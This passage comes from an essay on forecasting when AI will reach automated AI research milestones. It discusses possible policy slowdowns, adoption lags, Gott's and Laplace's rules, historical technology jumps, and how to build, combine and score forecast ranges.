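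Some company leaders are asking for stronger laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Ortutay reports that he also wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment.

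### Why forecasts usually leave out a slowdown

Most published forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's forecast of SAR in 2027, describe how soon AI could reach an endpoint if developers keep going as fast as they can. These forecasts are useful to a legislator deciding whether to slow AI down, who needs to know what would happen otherwise.

A deliberate slowdown is also hard to forecast. Forecasters have no earlier deliberate AI slowdown to extrapolate from, and Leicht says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody has yet worked out what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. The forecast can also affect the outcome, because a convincing warning that SAR is close makes governments more likely to act.

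But someone planning around the actual date needs to include the possibility of a slowdown. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to delay it past 2027. If the two are independent, the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 falls to 45%. It falls further if rapid progress makes a slowdown more likely.

The chance of a slowdown seems too high to ignore. Leicht expects governments to attempt one before long. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab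 should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But the delays companies have announced so far last weeks or months, so a forecast that assumes a delay of several years needs evidence of a much stronger commitment.

### Slow adoption

Even after agents can do a job, employers may take years to reorganize around them. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

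A simple model shows how such a large gap could arise. Suppose coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, while all the other work needed for a release, such as review, testing and deciding what to build, takes as long as before. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding originally took about 36% of the total time. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The true limit could be different, because the 2.8 comes from the study's highest figure, a 180% increase, and companies may learn to do the other work faster.

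A bank may need to change its software, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before an agent can take over a job it can already do. Delays like these lengthen the window only for someone who measures it by jobs replaced.

An AI company can reach AC or SAR without waiting for banks or other customers to adopt anything. Its researchers can start using a new model before release, and they have an unusually strong reason to reorganize their work around it.

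Slow adoption could still delay these milestones by reducing the revenue that helps pay for chips. That doesn't seem to be happening now. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them.

Strong demand could slow research if companies moved chips from research to serving paying customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers use 19% of the company's compute. Doubling that share at the expense of capabilities research would cut research's share from 64% to 45%, undoing about four months of growth in research compute.

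## How wide should the forecast range be?

Published forecasts for the end of the window run from 2027 to 2035 or later, so a single date isn't much use without a range. A forecaster can get a rough first range from rules that use only how long the window has lasted so far.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he had a 50% chance of seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. Three quarters of its life remains at the start of that period and one quarter at the end, so its remaining life would be between one third of its age and three times its age. Something of age *a* therefore has a 50% chance of lasting between *a*/3 and 3*a* longer. For the Wall, that meant between 2 years 8 months and 24 years, and it came down 20 years later. Gott published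 the rule in 1993 in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

In general, the chance that something will continue for at least Y times its current age is 1/(1 + Y). If the window opened in November 2025, it is one year old and has a 50% chance of lasting between 4 months and 3 years more. The 80% range is about six weeks to nine years. Dating the start to January 2025 nearly doubles these durations.

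Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day he published it. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reported that 295 of the 312 cases decided by then fell inside the 95% range, almost exactly as the rule predicts. But the 95% range for the time remaining runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For the musical *Cats*, which had been running for 3,885 days, that meant between 100 days and 415 more years. The physicist Carlton Caves objected that anyone could have given such a range without any analysis. He thought the test should be the high probabilities the rule gives to very long futures.

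Those probabilities can be absurd. In Caves (2000), *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The reasoning works for something known to be in progress whose age is unknown. Once the age is known, the forecaster should start from their earlier beliefs about total durations, rule out those shorter than the present age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, concluded that the rule should be used only when the phenomenon has no identifiable time scale. The window has at least one, because time horizons double every few months.

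Gott's rule may underestimate how long the window will last. People are asking when it will close partly because agents recently became useful, so they may be seeing an unusually early part of its life. Similarly, Gott wouldn't use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are invited to see its beginning. The rule's estimate of the time remaining also grows as time passes, when it should shrink. If the window is still open in December 2027, the median time remaining will have grown from one year to two, even if time horizons have risen tenfold.

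Gott's rule is still a decent check on overconfidence. It gives a one-in-three chance that a one-year-old window closes within six months, so a forecaster who puts that chance at 95%, or at 1%, needs strong evidence about AI itself.

### Laplace's rule and the break that already happened

Laplace's rule of succession estimates how likely an event is from how often it has happened before. After S events in T trials, the chance of one in the next trial is

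(S + 1) ÷ (T + 2)

Suppose METR's time horizons had followed one exponential for six years. The chance of a break in the seventh year would be 1/8, and if none came, the chance in the eighth would be 1/9. The chance of no break in either year would be 7/8 × 8/9 = 7/9, so the chance of a break within two years would be 2/9, or 22%. If speedups and slowdowns were equally likely, the chance of a speedup would be 11%.

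The answer depends a little on what counts as a trial. Six years contain three two-year trials, which give 20%, or 72 monthly ones, which give 25%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed this arbitrary choice with a formula for the chance of no event in the next t years:

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

If a trend has lasted six years without a break, the formula gives a 25% chance of a break in the next two years. When S is zero, the formula is the same as Gott's rule applied to the age of the trend.

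The larger problem is the premise. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so the six years weren't free of breaks. The record now covers almost eight years, and the chance of another break depends heavily on how many it contains:

| Breaks in eight years | Chance of another within two years |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One | 36% |
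| Two | 49% |

The better starting point seems to be 36%, because there is good evidence for a break in 2024 but not for a later one. The figure is rough because the rule assumes that breaks arrive at a constant average rate, which is doubtful if AI is starting to change how AI research is done. The rule also doesn't predict how large a break will be or in which direction.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

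A large enough jump could end the window almost overnight. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possibly sudden change and ended up with 38 trends in areas such as ship size, explosives, bridges and chess programs (AI Impacts, 2019).

The researchers measured a jump by how many years ahead of the old trend the progress arrived. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now brings it to 800. The old trend would have taken 100 years to rise that far, but it took 5, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump substantial if it was worth at least 10 years and large if it was worth at least 100. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible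 continuation of the old trend.

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Substantial (10 years or more) | 20 |
| Large (100 years or more) | 15 |
| Large and robust | 12 |

Large, robust jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of a trend's history, or a 0.1% chance per year. This rate is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

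The 0.1% can't be used directly for the window because AI progresses too fast for the study's thresholds to make much sense. At 3.6 months per doubling, ten years of progress is 33 doublings, which would take the time horizon from 40 hours to more than 200 million work-years. Only 20 months of progress would take it to one work-year, and a jump of that size would be too small for the study to have counted. The study's base rate supports giving very little weight to a century of AI progress arriving at once, but it leaves open the chance of a much smaller jump, which would be enough to end the window.

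The study's evidence on changes of pace may be more useful. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed fairly sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking, but it is a reason not to assume that progress will return to its earlier rate after an unusually good model.

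Fifteen out of 38 is 39%, which is close to the 36% from Laplace's rule, but the figures aren't comparable because the 39% covers whole histories, many longer than a century, and the 36% covers two years. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a break depends on how much time passes should therefore go below 36%. There is less reason to do so if it depends on the amount of progress, since AI may go through as many doublings in two years as a slower technology does in several decades.

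Some of the jumps also came from steady progress. Early aircraft got faster and flew further every year, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When that happened in 1919, the average speed of the fastest crossing rose about fourfold. Agents could improve just as steadily and still become able to replace an employee suddenly, when they acquire the last skill the job requires. A forecaster watching only the trend in time horizons would have trouble predicting that.

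### Two and a half years of data or seven

The forecaster also has to decide how much of the record to use. In the random-walk model that Farmer and Lafond tested on 53 technologies, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data is proportional to τ + τ²/m. For a forecast two years ahead,

- 2.5 years of data, back to mid-2024, give 2 + 4/2.5 = 3.6
- 7 years of data give 2 + 4/7 = 2.6

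The typical error is the square root of the variance, so nearly three times as much data reduces it by only 15%. Most of the remaining error comes from future shocks.

If the trend never changed and volatility is 0.6 doublings a year, the typical error after two years is 1.14 doublings with the short record and 0.96 with the long one. This volatility is equivalent to the 0.3 a quarter used earlier to compare old and new data. The long record therefore reduces the typical error by less than three weeks of progress, and even that small gain disappears if the pace has changed.

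Suppose horizons doubled every seven months for the first 4.5 years and every 3.6 months since. The average over all seven years is 2.3 doublings a year, while the current pace is 3.3. After two years, a forecast based on the average is too low by about 2.1 doublings, or a factor of more than four. With this bias included, the typical error with the long record is 2.3 doublings, twice the error with the short one.

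A small change of pace is enough to cancel the advantage of the longer record. With these numbers, the doubling time would only have to fall from 4.2 months to 3.6. A forecaster who thinks the pace changed in 2024 should therefore rely mostly on data since then, even though the range will be slightly wider.

### An illustrative range

The number of doublings left and the doubling time are both uncertain. For illustration, suppose the inputs are

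- 5 doublings remaining, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 10
- 4 months per doubling, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 6.4

Five doublings from 40 hours give a horizon of 1,280 hours, or almost eight working months. The range for the horizon runs from about six working weeks to 20 work-years. A range this wide is reasonable because forecasters disagree at least this much about which horizon would let an AI do a whole job or run research alone. The fastest doubling time in the forecast would be a clear acceleration, and the slowest is close to the pace before 2024.

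Both inputs are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, so the number of doublings, for instance, is as likely to be below half its median as above double it. The median time remaining is the product of the two medians, 5 × 4 = 20 months.

The range takes three steps:

1. On a bell curve, the 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side. The number of doublings has a range of a factor of 2 each way, so the standard deviation of its logarithm is ln(2)/1.28 = 0.54. For the doubling time it is ln(1.6)/1.28 = 0.37.
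2. If the two are independent, their variances add: 0.54² + 0.37² = 0.43. The combined standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.65.
3. The 80% range is therefore a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.65) = 2.3 each way, or from 9 to 46 months.

Counting from December 2026, the median falls in August 2028, and the range runs from about September 2027 to October 2030.

Uncertainty about the number of doublings contributes about two-thirds of the total variance (0.29 of 0.43). Learning that the doubling time is exactly four months would narrow the range only from 9–46 months to 10–40, while learning that exactly five doublings remain would narrow it to 12.5–32. With these inputs, a study of what agents need to do a whole job would improve the forecast more than another year of precise trend data.

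Other inputs would change how much of the variance comes from the number of doublings and how much from their pace. A forecaster with a specific benchmark in mind as the endpoint is far less uncertain about the number of doublings, so most of the variance comes from the pace.

Treating the endpoint and the doubling time as independent is also a simplification. Doublings could speed up as horizons get longer, so a more distant endpoint would go with a shorter average doubling time. A correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms narrows the range to 11–37 months. But someone who doubts that benchmark progress carries over to real work would expect both a more distant endpoint and slower progress toward it. A correlation of +0.5 widens the range to 7–55 months.

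### Adding a change of pace

This range covers uncertainty about the doubling time but not the possibility that it changes. To allow for a change, the forecaster can add a 25% chance of an acceleration that halves the time remaining and a 25% chance of a slowdown that doubles it. The combined 50% chance is about what the corrected Laplace's rule gives for a record with two breaks.

| Forecast | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
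|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pace | 9 months | 20 months | 46 months |
| 25% chance of acceleration | 7 months | 17 months | 42 months |
| 25% chance of slowdown | 10 months | 23 months | 60 months |
| 25% chance of each | 7 months | 20 months | 57 months |

If progress could either speed up or slow down, the median stays the same and the range widens, mostly at the long end. The chance that the window closes within a year rises from 22% to 27%, and the chance that it is still open after four years rises from 9% to 14%. A forecaster who has already widened the range for the doubling time to allow for these changes would count them twice by adding them again here.

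None of these forecasts allows for a permanent plateau, because a lognormal gives zero probability to never reaching the endpoint. A 5% chance of such a plateau would raise the upper end of the 80% range from 57 months to about 75, and a 10% chance would leave the range with no upper end.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), the researcher Nicholas Carlini argued for taking both extremes seriously. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they had improved only in "normal" ways after five. He still expected something fundamental to stop exponential growth, but he had no idea what, and most limits people had proposed before had been crossed. He compared AI with the American space program, whose share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years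 and then fell by half within five. People extrapolating from the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected a moon base. AI progress has been much faster since he wrote, which makes his slow scenario less likely but doesn't rule out a limit nobody has met yet.

### Keeping the forecast honest

A forecaster who builds only one model leaves out the chance that it is wrong, so it is better to run several and weight each one. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a model with only eight parameters that put 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032, as listed in METR's *Notes*. Suppose a forecaster gives three quarters of the weight to the constant-pace range above and one quarter to a model with a median in mid-2032 and the same relative spread. The combined median rises from 20 months to 25, and the 80% range becomes 10 to 84 months. The upper end moves by more than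 three years because most of the late dates come from the slower model.

The forecaster should average the models' probabilities for each date, not their medians. Averaging medians of 20 and 66 months gives 43 months, which is neither model's estimate, and hides how far apart the two estimates are.

Past accuracy is the best basis for weighting the models, but it often doesn't distinguish clearly between them. When Epoch AI compared eight growth curves, it repeated the comparison after dropping individual observations or short stretches of data. It kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns, and several survived for each measure. Spreading the weight across the survivors is safer than putting it all on the winner. Models that rely on the same data should also get less combined weight than the same number of independent models, because an error in METR's time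 horizons would affect every model that extrapolates them.

Forecasters should also state the conditions their forecast assumes. If a forecast assumes no slowdown and governments impose one, nobody can score it fairly, so the forecaster should also give a probability without that assumption. The forecast should name its endpoint and specify whether an unreleased model inside a company would count.

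Since the window may stay open for years, forecasters also need to make predictions that can be checked sooner. Cotra's January forecast is a good example because it included a measurement, a date and three percentiles, so by March she could tell that she wanted to change it. The illustrative inputs imply that the longest 50% time horizon in June 2027 should be about 113 hours, with an 80% range from 77 to 211. Forecasters should name the task suite in the prediction, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributed changes in its estimates mainly to new tasks and random noise. They should also specify a fallback, since METR may measure a model late or not at all.

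Carlini suggests committing in advance to a result that would change your mind. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the existing pace continues, 25% that it doubles right away, and 25% that it halves right away. If the horizon in June is 70 hours, the chance of the slowdown should rise from 25% to about 67%. Measurement error would make this change somewhat smaller. Working this out in December makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result in June.

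A good score has to penalize width as well as misses, or Gott's rule would get the best score almost every time. One standard score for an 80% range adds its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. The 9–46 month range scores 37 if the outcome is inside it. Gott's 80% range for a one-year-old window is 107 months wide, so it scores better only if the window closes within about two months or lasts more than 53 months.

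It takes time to tell whether a forecaster is well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions with 80% ranges will miss four or more of them about 12% of the time. Predictions about the same trend aren't independent, because one unexpected change of pace could make them all wrong. Predictions about different things, such as time horizons, success rates on real work and companies' use of agents, therefore give a better test.
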